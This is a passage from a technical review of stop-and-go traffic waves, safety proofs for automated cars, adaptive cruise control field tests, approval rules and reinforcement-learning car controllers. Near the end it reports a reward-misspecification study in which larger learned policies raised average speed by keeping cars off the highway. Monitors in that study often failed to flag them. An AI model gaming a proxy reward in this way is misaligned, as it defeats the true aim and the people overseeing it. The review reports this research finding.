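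Measurement errors also matter more in a wave. Chen and colleagues' filter uses the acceleration of the car ahead, which is almost zero in steady traffic but changes constantly in a wave. With a lag of 0.6 seconds, an error of 2 m/s² in that acceleration shifts the filter's limit by about 0.7 m/s². Koopman and colleagues add that there is always a small probability that sensor noise will produce a run of bad readings, so no proof about a real car can be completely certain.

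### When every car obeys the rules

Koopman and colleagues also describe situations that become unsafe even though every car has followed RSS. In one, two cars descend into an icy valley with a long gap between them. The first slides through the bottom and up the other side, then slides backwards into the second, which cannot stop either. RSS assumes that the car ahead does not roll backwards and that the road's grip stays constant during the manoeuvre.

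Koopman and colleagues also list a case that matters more for waves. A car that hits something can stop much faster than its brakes allow, and so faster than RSS assumes. Their example is a boulder falling onto the road, but a rear-end crash has the same effect. If a wave makes two human drivers collide, the RSS guarantee can therefore also fail for the automated car behind them.

Drivers who change lanes threaten the guarantee more often. The proof assumes that the car starts with a safe gap, and a driver who cuts in shortens it. Suppose an automated car is travelling at 90 km/h with the 78-metre gap that RSS requires for a response time of 1 second. A 5-metre car enters the middle of the gap at the same speed, leaving 36.5 metres. After its response time, the automated car must brake at 4 m/s² for about 1.3 seconds, slowing by 19 km/h, before its gap is safe again. The cut-in causes no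 crash, but this drop in speed is nearly four times the 5 km/h drop that started the wave behind car A.

The automated car would hit the car that cut in if that car immediately braked at 8 m/s² and the automated car braked at only 4 m/s². The automated car has lost its safety guarantee, but it could still stop in time if it also braked at 8 m/s². A shorter gap would make cutting in harder, but it would also leave the automated car less room to stop. If the car ahead instead swerves out of the lane and reveals a stationary one, the speed difference suddenly equals the automated car's full speed.

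Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many small regions, such as flat dry motorway or icy hill, and proving safety separately in each. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has identified the right region. Stop-and-go traffic could be one of these regions, with its own limits on speed differences and braking. But if the car switches to a region that requires a longer gap, its current gap may immediately be too short, and it has to brake. It would do better to recognise the wave early and ease off before reaching it.

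The automated car's guarantee can therefore still hold in a wave if engineers base its limits on emergency braking and large speed differences, and if the car's brakes, sensors and starting gap match what the proof assumes. If they base the limits on smooth traffic, the guarantee may fail once the wave has grown. Even cautious limits do not cover every collision ahead or every car that cuts in.

### Crashes in stop-and-go traffic

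Zheng, Ahn and Monsere also tested whether waves make crashes more likely. They began with 242 crashes on the Portland freeway during evening rush hours from 2004 to 2007. They removed those with uncertain times, bad traffic data, impaired drivers or no congestion beforehand, which left 82, including 71 rear-end crashes. They compared traffic in the ten minutes before each crash with congested traffic at the same place and time of day, in similar weather, on four days without a crash.

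Crashes were more likely when speeds had varied more. Each extra 1 mph (1.6 km/h) in the standard deviation of speed raised the odds of a crash by about 8 per cent on average. At the average standard deviation of 5 mph, the estimated odds were about 1.5 times as high as in traffic moving at a steady speed. Measures of average traffic, such as mean speed, predicted crashes less consistently.

The statistical evidence is moderate. Zheng, Ahn and Monsere repeated the analysis with 20 random selections of crash-free days. Speed variation was in the best model 18 times, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for its effect lay entirely above "no effect" in only 10 of the 20. Roadworks, lane closures and earlier incidents could have caused both the waves and the crashes, and the study did not control for them. The researchers also had to infer the times of some crashes from sudden changes in traffic,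 so the data for traffic before a crash may include a little of the slowdown after it. The severity of such crashes is also uncertain. The paper's review of earlier research mentions a study based on simulated data in which congestion made crashes more frequent but milder, and a study of London that did not support this.

Video recordings give more direct evidence of how a wave leads to a crash. Davis and Swenson (2006), in *Collective responsibility for freeway rear-ending accidents?*, reconstructed the movements of cars in three filmed freeway collisions and simulated how different driving would have changed the outcome. In each case, the drivers who collided had been following too closely. But at least one driver further ahead who did not crash had probably taken longer to react than their headway, the time gap to the car in front. If that driver had reacted within the headway, the collision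 behind would probably not have happened.

The reason is that a driver whose reaction time is longer than the time headway uses up stopping distance that the next driver needs. Suppose five cars are travelling at 90 km/h with headways of 1 second, and every driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. The first car brakes to a standstill at 4 m/s². Each follower then has 12.5 metres less in which to stop than the car ahead:

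| Car | Distance in which it must stop | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 m | 4.0 m/s² |
| 2 | 66 m | 4.8 m/s² |
| 3 | 53 m | 5.9 m/s² |
| 4 | 41 m | 7.7 m/s² |
| 5 | 28 m | 11.1 m/s² |

All the followers drive the same way, but the fifth driver crashes because no ordinary car can brake at 11.1 m/s². The University of Minnesota's *What's really behind rear-end highway crashes?* describes later research that applied the same idea to recordings of 41 waves in which traffic stopped, and estimated how likely a crash was in particular traffic conditions.

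### The human drivers behind

An automated car can interrupt this sequence. Suppose the fourth car is automated, with a response time of 0.3 seconds and a headway of 1.5 seconds. It gains 30 metres of stopping distance instead of losing 12.5, so it can stop by braking at 3.8 m/s². The human driver behind must then brake at 4.4 m/s², which is hard but feasible.

The automated car protects that driver only if it uses the extra distance to brake more gently. If it brakes at 8 m/s² instead, it is just as safe from hitting the car ahead, but the driver behind would have to brake at almost 12 m/s² to stop in time, and hits it. RSS permits this because it caps a car's braking only at the rate assumed in the proof for the car behind, which is 8 m/s² with Hasuo's values. That cap protects a follower who keeps the full RSS gap, but not a driver 1 second behind. A per-vehicle safety guarantee therefore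 does not protect neighbouring drivers, even when every assumption behind it holds.

Zhou, Yan and Yang tried to make an automated car protect the human drivers behind it. They trained a controller by reinforcement learning and added a filter that applies the same minimum time headway to the automated car and its followers. As in the design of Yu and colleagues, the filter may relax this rule for the followers but not for the automated car. Zhou, Yan and Yang call the result a system-level safety guarantee, but this exception means the followers have no guarantee.

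In simulations of five cars with the automated one in the middle, the filter helped both groups. When the car ahead braked suddenly, the range of braking strengths and durations the automated car could handle safely grew by almost 60 per cent. When the driver behind accelerated by mistake, that driver stayed safe an average of 0.8 seconds longer, because the automated car moved forward to make room. The simulated drivers followed the optimal velocity model except for the mistakes the researchers introduced, so the gains with real people could be smaller.

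*Enforcing Cooperative Safety for Reinforcement Learning-based Mixed-Autonomy Platoon Control* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several automated cars that cooperate to protect everyone behind the first of them. Each automated car predicts what its neighbours will do and adds a margin for prediction error. The method assumes that every vehicle, including those driven by people, broadcasts its position and speed by radio. Without those broadcasts, an automated car would have to rely on its rear sensors, which may not detect a driver several cars back who is following too closely.

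## How automated cars on the road behave, and what approval tests check

Most measurements of how automated cars pass on traffic waves come from cars with adaptive cruise control (ACC). Manufacturers keep these systems' rules secret, so researchers put an ACC car behind a lead car that changes speed, record how the ACC car responds, and work out whether a long line of such cars would amplify the speed changes.

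### Seven cars and a fitted model

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles (about 1,900 km). A lead car on ordinary cruise control changed between set speeds, and the test car followed using adaptive cruise control at its shortest or longest gap setting. In one test, the lead car alternated between 55 and 49 mph (89 and 79 km/h). In another, it slowed by between 6 and 20 mph (10 and 32 km/h) for five seconds at a time.

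To describe the hidden controllers, Gunter and colleagues used the optimal velocity model with two changes. The desired speed V(h) rises linearly with the gap, as it does for a car that keeps a fixed time headway, and the car responds to the gap and the speed of the car ahead after a delay. The model has five unknown numbers: A, B, the time headway, the standstill gap and the delay. To estimate them, a computer simulates a follower behind the leader's recorded speed and adjusts the numbers to minimize the average squared difference between the simulated and real followers' speeds.

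The fitted numbers can then go into the string-stability condition, A + 2B ≥ 2V′. In this version of the model, the delay only makes the condition harder to meet. Three of the seven cars give these results:

| Car | Gap setting | Time headway | A + 2B (per second) | 2V′ (per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size sedan | shortest | 0.82 s | 0.72 | 2.44 |
| Full-size sedan | longest | 2.05 s | 0.36 | 0.97 |
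| Compact SUV | shortest | 0.54 s | 0.59 | 3.68 |
| Compact SUV | longest | 1.85 s | 0.48 | 1.08 |
| Full-size SUV | shortest | 0.55 s | 0.54 | 3.64 |
| Full-size SUV | longest | 1.76 s | 0.34 | 1.13 |

All seven cars were string unstable at both headway settings, and A + 2B was less than half the required value in all 14 fits. A longer headway lowers the required value, but all seven cars also responded more weakly to relative speed at the longest setting, which offsets part of the benefit.

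Gunter and colleagues checked the result for the full-size sedan with a real platoon of seven, which followed a computer-controlled leader at 80 km/h with their ACC at the shortest setting. The leader quickly slowed by 6 mph (10 km/h), and each car behind it slowed more than the one ahead. The last car fell below 40 km/h, this ACC's minimum speed, so the system switched off and the driver had to take over. By then the drop in speed had grown to 25 mph (40 km/h), an average increase of about 23 per cent from each car to the next. The model of a typical human driver with a delay predicted an increase of at most 3 per cent.

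### How far to trust the fit

Very different gains can reproduce the same recording almost equally well. In *Modeling and assessing adaptive cruise control stability*, Stern, Gunter and Work fitted the model without a delay to data from a 2015 electric car and found it string unstable. They then repeated the fit with only string-stable values allowed. The error rose by 26 per cent at the shortest gap setting but by only 7 per cent at the longest. The string-stable fit required very different gains, but a 7 per cent difference in error is weak evidence for choosing one set over the other.

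When fitting the model to the seven newer cars, Gunter and colleagues allowed delays of up to 1 second, and three of the 14 best fits have a delay within a hundredth of a second of that limit. The true delays may be longer, or the fitted values may compensate for something the model leaves out. The model also treats speeding up and slowing down alike, which did not suit one car, a hybrid that braked well but accelerated modestly. At that car's shortest setting, the simulated gap was wrong by 9.5 metres in the test with short dips in speed.

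These errors do not necessarily exaggerate the instability. When Gunter and colleagues simulated the platoon test with the fitted model, the last car slowed to just under 54 km/h, whereas the real one slowed to below 40 km/h.

Some of the evidence comes directly from road tests. Vanderbilt University's *Road test proves adaptive cruise control can add to traffic jam problem* reports that the following car slowed down more than the leader in every test. In a platoon, the effect grew from car to car, but only one car model was tested this way, at its shortest following-distance setting. For the other six models, growth along a line of cars is an inference from two-car tests.

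Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, studied the same 2015 electric car and found that, although it was string unstable, simulated platoons of moderate size could still damp some disturbances. They warn that their result does not show whether ACC is better or worse than human drivers, who may be string unstable too.

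### Short gaps, long gaps and hills

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested ACC cars in campaigns in 2018 and 2019 and published the recordings as a database called OpenACC. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, a review by Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), describes one campaign in Sweden with five cars from four manufacturers. The cars took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to respond and were clearly string unstable. Across the database, short time headways led to instability and longer ones favoured stability.

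The campaign with the most cars took place in Hungary in October 2019. Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues (2021), in *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control*, drove ten cars of different makes behind a leader at 30 to 60 km/h and changed their order between runs. They analysed the recordings directly, without fitting a model. On a nearly level test area, the leader slowed by a set amount, and the result depended on the gap setting:

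- At the shortest setting, the disturbance more than doubled between the second car and the last.
- At the medium setting, its size stayed about the same.
- At the longest setting, it shrank by almost half.

These are medians over many runs, and they held regardless of the order of the cars. Ciuffo and colleagues put the typical response time at 1 to 1.5 seconds. If all of that were delay in carrying out commands, the headway would have to be at least 2 to 3 seconds, because it must be at least twice the delay. It is therefore not surprising that short settings failed.

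A second track had hills and bends. The leader held a nearly constant speed on cruise control, but the followers reacted to the road as well as to each other. Where a descent turned into a climb, the first car in a platoon at the shortest setting slowed to 26 km/h and the last to almost 10 km/h. Even at the longest setting, the disturbance grew over the first few cars and shrank only towards the back. Cars that damp waves on level ground may therefore amplify them on a hilly road.

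Safety also got worse towards the back of the platoons at the shortest setting. On the hilly track, some of the last cars were closing on the car ahead so fast that they would have hit it within 1.5 seconds at that speed, even though nobody at the front had braked. Ciuffo and colleagues, who were in the cars, write that they were not confident that even expert drivers could have avoided a crash if the disturbance had been stronger.

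### Do newer cars do better?

Electric cars may have an advantage, because an electric motor delivers its force almost at once and can slow the car smoothly. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (Geffen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compared electric and combustion cars in OpenACC, matching cases where the car ahead had driven similarly. With ACC on, the electric cars varied less in speed although they followed more closely. They had over 85 per cent fewer safety-critical events, and their platoons emitted up to 26 per cent less.

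The comparison includes 269 electric following cars but only 57 with combustion engines, and it covers only pairs of cars, so it does not show that a line of electric cars damps waves. The 2015 car that Stern and colleagues found unstable was also electric. A quick motor removes one source of delay, but the controller still determines how strongly the car responds.

Geffen and colleagues published their study in 2026, but the recordings are several years old. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* concludes that current commercial ACC is not string stable, but most of the tests of production cars it reviews date from 2021 or earlier. Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication*, report that current cars at short headways may lack even platoon stability, a simpler requirement for how a finite group of cars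 responds to a disturbance. The American motoring organisation AAA tested driver assistance in 2024 models in traffic, but it measured how often drivers had to intervene, not stability.

None of these studies reports how much each car amplifies a wave for models from 2024 to 2026. Software and sensors have changed since 2019, so newer cars may well behave differently, but there is no good evidence yet that they damp waves.

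### A human platoon against simulated ACC

*Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, June 2026) argues that human drivers are better at this than ACC. Zhou, Jin and colleagues took recordings of the human drivers in the 25-car Hefei platoon, then replaced the 24 followers with simulated ACC cars behind the same leader. The simulated cars all had the same settings, taken from one of the models that Gunter and colleagues had fitted.

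In the run they show in detail, the leader averaged about 39 km/h. The human drivers' speeds fluctuated, but no organised wave formed. The simulated ACC cars turned small changes in the leader's speed into six separate stop-and-go waves. Zhou and colleagues compared four runs in all:

| Run | Average speed | Spread of speeds, human / ACC | Fuel per 100 km, human / ACC | ACC fuel use relative to human |
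|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 28 km/h | 6 / 31 km/h | 6.1 / 28.5 litres | 4.7 times |
| Mild disturbance | 29 km/h | 12 / 35 km/h | 6.3 / 31.1 litres | 5.0 times |
| Strong disturbance | 45 km/h | 27 / 47 km/h | 7.4 / 32.0 litres | 4.3 times |
| Repeated stop-and-go | 13 km/h | 7 / 19 km/h | 8.2 / 22.1 litres | 2.7 times |

The spread is the standard deviation of speed. The average speeds were almost equal, so the extra fuel comes from repeated braking and acceleration. Carbon dioxide emissions rise by the same factors because the study calculates them directly from fuel use.

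Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how people choose gaps. They analysed the Hefei recordings, a second experiment with 11 drivers and 109 runs, and recordings from American freeways. Drivers' largest gaps (the 95th percentile) grow slowly with speed up to a turning point, then much faster. In the second experiment, the turning point lay between about 14 and 34 km/h. ACC cars in OpenACC have no such turning point, and their gaps grow roughly in a straight line with speed. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the extra room lets a human driver absorb a small slowdown gradually, while identical ACC cars all respond alike and reinforce the wave.

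The fuel figures are unreliable as an estimate for real ACC because they compare measured human driving with a simulation in which cars do things that real cars cannot. The model limits commanded acceleration to 3 m/s², yet in the run with a strong disturbance the root mean square of acceleration (a measure of its typical size) is 8.5 m/s². Speeding up and slowing down must nearly balance over a long run, so if no car speeds up at more than 3 m/s², a value of 8.5 is possible only if some car brakes at 24 m/s² or harder. That is more than twice what an emergency stop on a dry road can achieve. Even the stable run requires braking at nearly 13 m/s². The fuel calculation ignores braking, but it includes the fuel the cars use to accelerate again after these impossible slowdowns.

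The simulation also uses the model at lower speeds than Gunter and colleagues tested. They kept all their tests above 40 km/h because four of the seven cars switch off their ACC below that speed. Three of the four simulated runs have an average speed below 30 km/h.

Ciuffo and colleagues offer a better comparison, because they drove the same kind of platoon on the hilly track both by hand and with ACC. They measured how much more energy the followers needed at the wheels than the leader did:

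| Leader's speed | ACC, shortest setting | ACC, longest setting | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 29% more | 10% more | 14% more |
| 50 km/h | 29% more | 22% more | 17% more |
| 60 km/h | 24% more | 2% more | 11% more |

Assuming the lead cars used equal energy, ACC at the shortest setting needed about 11 to 14 per cent more than human drivers, not several times as much. At the longest setting, ACC did better than human drivers at two of the three speeds. These platoons had fewer than 25 cars and the results varied a lot between cars, so the extra energy use could be larger in a long line. The measurements agree with Zhou and colleagues only for short gaps, and even there the effect is far smaller.

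The claim that human drivers dissipate disturbances also needs qualifying, because the human platoon did not reliably damp them, although it did not turn every one into a wave. Jiang and colleagues had found in the same experiment that speeds varied more towards the back, where some cars stopped. Zhou and colleagues chose their four runs to represent different conditions, which they describe as ranging up to "strongly amplified oscillation".

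This removes much of the apparent conflict with the circuit experiments, in which human drivers made jams by themselves. The same people could form a jam on a circuit and drive smoothly in Hefei. The circuit's fixed length kept drivers close together, and every disturbance came back around to them. In Hefei, drivers could fall back as far as they liked, and a disturbance ended once it passed the last car.

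Any advantage human drivers have could also be explained more simply, by a stronger response to relative speed rather than by variability. Zhao and Yu (2025), in *From Micro to Macro Flow Modeling*, fitted the optimal velocity model to 40 human drivers on a ring road and to ACC cars from three data sets. B, the response to relative speed, was above 1 per second for most of the human drivers and below 1 for most of the ACC cars. A stronger response makes a line more stable, whether or not the drivers are alike. The 14 ACC fits fail the stability condition because their gains are too weak for their headways, and a line of identical cars with strong enough gains would damp waves. Zhao and Yu also found that two cars of the same class can differ more than the class averages do, so "human" and "ACC" are rough categories.

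Zhou and colleagues limit their conclusion to the kind of rule-based ACC they simulated and say that learned controllers may behave differently. Real ACC cars at short gap settings amplify waves, and human drivers in a comparable platoon can amplify them less. To measure the difference, researchers would need to drive a long platoon of real ACC cars at low speed behind the leader from Hefei.

### Driverless cars and learned controllers

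ACC results cannot be assumed to apply to driverless cars or cars with learned controllers. A robotaxi has more sensors than an ACC car, can track several vehicles at once, and runs different software. It might amplify waves less than an ACC car does, or more, and only measurements can show which.

The closest road test of supervised driver assistance is from 2019. According to Korbmacher and colleagues, seven cars that steered themselves within the lane and controlled their own speed drove almost 500 km as a platoon on public roads. Other drivers kept cutting in, and groups of more than three or four automated cars became so unstable that they risked colliding when speeds oscillated. Because an ACC system set the cars' speed, the test adds to the evidence about ACC but does not show how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or any other learned system would behave.

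Most studies of driverless cars rely on recordings that companies have published, mainly the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Geffen and colleagues cite research in which highly automated cars kept longer time headways and larger standstill gaps than human drivers. Longer headways should help stability but are not enough on their own, since all seven of the 2018 ACC cars were unstable at headways of 1.7 to 2.1 seconds.

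The Waymo recordings are also poorly suited to studying waves. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) list several reasons in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* The data consist of 103,354 clips of driving from before 2021. Each clip lasts 20 seconds, which covers less than two cycles of an 11-second wave and less than one cycle of the 35-second swings that the full-size sedan amplifies most. Waymo's processing also smooths each car's path using frames from before and after each moment, which removes errors but can also remove the stop-and-go oscillations that traffic researchers look for.

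Zhang and colleagues checked the Waymo data against independent recordings. In January 2023 they followed driverless robotaxis around Phoenix in a helicopter with a high-resolution camera, and compared how the cars moved off at traffic lights, followed other cars and changed lanes. In all three situations, the behaviour they filmed fell outside the range in the Waymo data, which contained too few short headways and abrupt decelerations. A model based only on the published data could therefore show robotaxis driving more smoothly than they do.

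Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison cannot identify the cause. The helicopter recordings come from one area and a later year, and the software had changed by then. They also show one robotaxi at a time among human drivers, on city streets with traffic lights. Measuring waves would require a driverless car with several vehicles behind it on a road without lights, and ideally several driverless cars in a row. Such data are hard to collect in ordinary traffic because, as Zhao and Yu point out, an outside observer often cannot tell whether a car is automated or which driving mode is on.

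Robotaxis can also block a road without a traffic wave. In San Francisco in December 2025, robotaxis obstructed streets by stopping at about the same time. Cars that run the same software can all stop in response to the same outside event, even if they are streets apart. String stability does not prevent this, because no disturbance passes from car to car. Remedies include improving how the cars handle unusual situations and how quickly staff can move them.

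### What approval tests check

A manufacturer can sell an ACC system without showing what it does to the traffic behind it. Ciuffo and colleagues explain that regulators treat ACC as a comfort feature. The driver remains responsible, so the law sets no requirements the system must meet before sale.

ISO 15622, an industry standard, covers the performance and testing of ACC. Korbmacher and colleagues give its range of time headways as 0.8 to 2.2 seconds. A headway within this range does not ensure string stability, since all seven 2018 cars had fitted headways inside it at their longest setting and all seven were unstable.

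Automated systems that take over responsibility from the driver need approval. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, was the first international rule for such systems. It originally covered systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways at up to 60 km/h. It required the car to obey traffic rules, set safety requirements and tests for them, and fixed a minimum time headway for each speed. Ciuffo and colleagues found no requirement or test for string stability in it. The minimum headways were also close to those of the ACC cars they had tested, so a car could meet the rule and still amplify waves, just as a car with a per-vehicle safety guarantee can.

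This finding applies to the 2020 text, which predates EU Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles, the newer UN rules on automated driving systems and the industry standard IEEE 2846. When Ciuffo and colleagues wrote, a UN working group had included among its general principles that automated cars should not disrupt the normal flow of traffic. This principle will have little effect until someone defines disruption and how to measure it. One definition would be a limit on how much each car may amplify changes in speed.

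Ciuffo and colleagues propose making string stability an explicit requirement, both for ACC and for more automated cars. Manufacturers could choose how to meet it:

- They could raise the shortest gap setting, at some cost in road capacity.
- They could make the system respond faster.
- They could let it respond to several vehicles ahead, as attentive human drivers do.

The third option is for a car's radar to track two vehicles ahead instead of one, which needs no radio links between cars. Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2022) report in *Multianticipation for string stable Adaptive Cruise Control and increased motorway capacity* that this can make an ACC car string stable in a wide range of situations. *Experimental investigation of the multianticipation mechanism*, also from the Joint Research Centre, describes experiments on whether commercial driver-assistance systems already track two vehicles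 ahead.

The main objection to such a requirement is that it is hard to verify. Ciuffo and colleagues accept that no test can cover every driving condition and call for more research. Their results show that a test could easily mislead, because at the longest gap setting the ten cars would have passed on the level track but failed on the hilly one. At the shortest setting they would have failed on both. An approval test would therefore have to use the shortest gap a driver can select and include a change of slope.

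A two-car test would be cheaper and would catch the worst systems, since every ACC car that Gunter and colleagues tested slowed more than its leader. But it could miss a problem that builds up over several cars. On the hilly track, the leader barely slowed, but the last car dropped to almost 10 km/h.

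## How training and verification shape a learned controller's effect on traffic

If a hand-written ACC rule amplifies waves, an engineer can raise one of its gains. A learned controller has no such gain, so engineers influence it indirectly, through the information it receives, the reward or recordings they train it on, and the checks they make before it drives on a road.

### What a car-following policy learns from

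In *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow*, Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a typical learned controller. At each step, the network takes the car's speed, its gap to the car ahead, that car's relative speed and the target time headway, and outputs an acceleration between −4 and 2 m/s². It is therefore a car-following model like the earlier ones, except that the function from inputs to acceleration is learned through training.

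In each training run, the learned car followed a single leader, whose movements came from recordings made on a freeway near San Francisco in 2005. The car received a score at every step, and over 2,000 runs the training algorithm adjusted the network to increase the total. The score is a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | What changes the score |
|---|---|
| Time to collision | A penalty if the car would hit the one ahead within a set time at their present speeds |
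| Jerk | A penalty for changing acceleration abruptly |
| Headway | A reward that peaks when the gap matches the wanted time headway |
| Speed | A penalty that grows with the square of the excess over the speed limit |
| Fuel | A reward for distance covered per unit of fuel |

During training, a collision replaces all the other reward terms with a large fixed penalty. This discourages collisions but does not rule them out, so a manufacturer would still need something like a safety filter.

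No term measures how much the car amplifies a speed change for the cars behind it, and none could, because this set-up had no cars behind it.

The policy may still damp waves, because the headway term indirectly favours damping. A car that kept its time headway T₀ exactly would have an amplification of 1/√(1 + ω²T₀²), which is below 1 at every frequency. With a headway of 1.5 seconds, it would pass on 76 per cent of the amplitude of an oscillation with an 11-second period.

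But a gap 20 per cent too long reduces the reward by less than 2 per cent of the headway term's maximum, so the policy can trade accurate following for a better score on comfort or fuel.

The jerk penalty may work against smooth following. It grows with the fourth root of the jerk, so jerk at 1 per cent of the maximum incurs 32 per cent of the maximum penalty. Under this term alone, one abrupt correction incurs a smaller total penalty than many gentle ones that add up to the same change. This could encourage a car to delay its corrections, which makes waves grow. The net effect can't be predicted from the reward alone, so someone has to measure the trained policy.

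### What a flow-density curve leaves out

To see how the policy affects traffic, Kumar and colleagues simulated a long line of cars. The first learned car followed a simulated leader whose speed ranged from 0 to 90 km/h, the second followed the first, and so on, until they had 100 trajectories. They compared the policy with the Intelligent Driver Model, which stood in for human drivers, at a headway of 1.5 seconds.

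Road capacity rose from 1,596 vehicles per hour with only simulated human drivers to 1,716 with only learned cars, a gain of 7.52 per cent. The gain was only 2.25 per cent when three in every four cars were learned, so most of the increase came from replacing the last quarter of human drivers. Headway affected capacity more than the switch to learned cars did. When 60 per cent of the learned cars kept a 1-second headway and the rest kept longer ones, capacity was 1,773 vehicles per hour. When 60 per cent kept a 2-second headway, it was 1,508.

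Fuel efficiency improved by 28.98 per cent above 50 km/h but by only 1.86 per cent below that speed, where stop-and-go waves do most of their damage. The comparison used only one follower behind each of 403 recorded leaders, so it leaves out the extra fuel that cars further back would burn if the policy amplified waves.

The capacity figures are also of little use for predicting waves, because a flow-density curve describes steady traffic. Kumar and colleagues counted cars only in stretches where all of them moved at nearly the same steady speed, which excludes the places where a wave is growing or fading. In the optimal velocity model, the curve V alone determines the flow at each density, while A and B help determine whether the flow is stable. For the filtered car in the earlier example, raising B from 0.3 to 0.6 per second makes small swings shrink instead of grow, without changing the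 flow-density curve.

Comparing the speed swings at the front and back of the 100 simulated trajectories could have answered the question, but Kumar and colleagues do not report this comparison. They acknowledge that their capacity results come from only one leader trajectory, so a different pattern of disturbances might give different results.

### Rewarding the flow on a ring road

Engineers can also reward a car for how well all the traffic moves. Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues (2017) did this with *Flow*, an open-source framework for training automated cars in simulated traffic. They simulated a ring road with 22 cars, as in the first Japanese experiment. One car had a learned controller, and the other 21 followed the Intelligent Driver Model with random errors. For the first 75 seconds of each run, the car with the learned controller drove like the others so that a wave could form. After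 that, its reward was the average speed of all 22 cars, minus a penalty for acceleration.

The reward depended on the whole ring, but the controller received only its car's speed, the gap to the car ahead and that car's relative speed, so a real car could use it without radio links. The simplest version was a network with two layers of three units each, and training took six hours on three laptop processors.

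Wu and colleagues compared the learned controllers with two hand-written ones from an earlier field experiment. One, FollowerStopper, must be given a target speed. On a 260-metre ring, 4.15 m/s (15 km/h) was the highest fixed target at which it removed the waves. The learned controllers brought traffic close to 4.82 m/s (17 km/h), the speed of uniform flow at that density. The second hand-written controller can adjust to the density, but when its settings were tuned for the 260-metre ring, its performance fell quickly in denser traffic.

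The learned controllers also worked at densities slightly outside those they had met in training. Wu and colleagues trained them on rings of 220 to 270 metres (81–100 cars per kilometre) and tested them on rings of 210 to 290 metres (76–105 cars per kilometre). Policies trained without random driver errors still worked when the errors were added. The simulated drivers followed the same basic model in training and testing, so these results do not show that the controllers would work with real drivers.

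The learned controllers left larger gaps ahead of their cars than the hand-written ones did. This does no harm on a single lane, but on a motorway other drivers would move into the gaps. Wu and colleagues suggest that the reward should account for this.

A policy trained on a small ring can also learn to exploit the fact that the effects of its car's actions soon travel around the ring to the cars in front, which would not happen on an open road. Kreidieh, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Generalizable Multi-Lane Mixed-Autonomy Behaviors in Single Lane Representations of Traffic*, tried to prevent this. They first trained one automated car on a short ring, then used the resulting policy as the starting point for two cars on a ring twice as long, and so on for larger rings. To imitate lane changes, they made cars appear and disappear at random.

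The new reward penalized each learned car for departing from the uniform-flow speed and for accelerating. It replaced a reward based on the ring's average speed, because with several learned cars it is hard to tell how much each one contributed to that average. An acceleration of 1 m/s² drew the same penalty as being 4.5 m/s away from the uniform-flow speed. A car that holds this speed passes on very little of a wave, so the reward discourages amplification even though it doesn't measure it directly. Training on larger rings with random lane changes made the policies much better at smoothing traffic on a simulated section of the I-210 freeway in Los Angeles.

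Liu, Halder and colleagues (2025), in *Learn2Drive*, put the driver behind into the objective. Their neural controller maximises

cos φ × (own benefit) + sin φ × (benefit to others)

where φ is an angle between 0 and 90 degrees. At 0 degrees the car considers only its own energy use, and at 90 degrees only the traffic behind it. In their simulations, moving from the first towards the second raised the average speed of the following vehicles by at least 38.39 per cent and damped their oscillations. The comparison is with a car that ignores its followers to save its own energy, so it does not show how much the controller would improve on a human driver or an ordinary ACC.

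### Higher average speed, longer journeys

A reward for good traffic can still produce bad traffic if it measures the wrong thing. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied this with the Flow simulator. In their main traffic example, cars from a slip road join a highway, and a learned policy controls some of the cars. The true aim was short journeys with little acceleration, but they trained the policy on a proxy, a substitute that is easier to measure. They then made the networks larger to see whether a more capable policy served the true aim better or worse. They tried four proxies in traffic:

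| Proxy | Effect of a larger network on the true aim |
|---|---|
| Too small a penalty for acceleration | no drop |
| Too small a penalty for lane changes | sudden drop |
| Average speed in place of journey time | sudden drop |
| Speed measured only near the merge | sudden drop |

When trained to maximize average speed as a proxy, small networks learned to merge their cars, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. Suppose there are 19 cars on the highway and one on the slip road. If that car merges and all 20 cars then drive at 15 m/s, the average speed is 15 m/s. If it stays on the slip road, its passengers never arrive, but the other cars drive at 20 m/s and the average rises to 19 m/s.

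Average speed was also the main part of the reward in the ring experiments, but it caused no such problem there. Cars cannot overtake on a single-lane ring, so over a long run they all have the same average speed, and a policy cannot raise the average by slowing one car to speed up the others. A reward that works on a ring can therefore fail on a road with a junction.

A proxy that correlates well with the true reward in early tests can still lead to failure. Average speed may have been a poor proxy in the merging example, where it tended to fall when the true reward rose. But Pan and colleagues found similar failures where the proxy and the true reward usually rose together.

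The failures were also hard to foresee or detect. The change from merging to stopping came suddenly as the networks grew, so results from smaller networks did little to predict it. Pan and colleagues tried to flag bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a small, trusted network. In the average-speed example, the best of three detectors scored 71 per cent and the other two scored 53 and 55, where guessing would score 50.

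Penalizing acceleration too little was the proxy most closely related to stop-and-go driving, and it did no damage in these tests. However, the tests did not measure string stability, and a policy that slightly amplifies waves would be harder to notice than a car that refuses to merge.

### When self-interest helps everyone

Cars trained only for their own benefit do not always make traffic worse. In *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, Chen, Li and Zhang (2025) trained automated cars to maximise their own speed. The cars did not coordinate and could see no further than 100 metres. In a range of simulated scenarios, they and the human drivers around them formed arrangements that benefited both groups.

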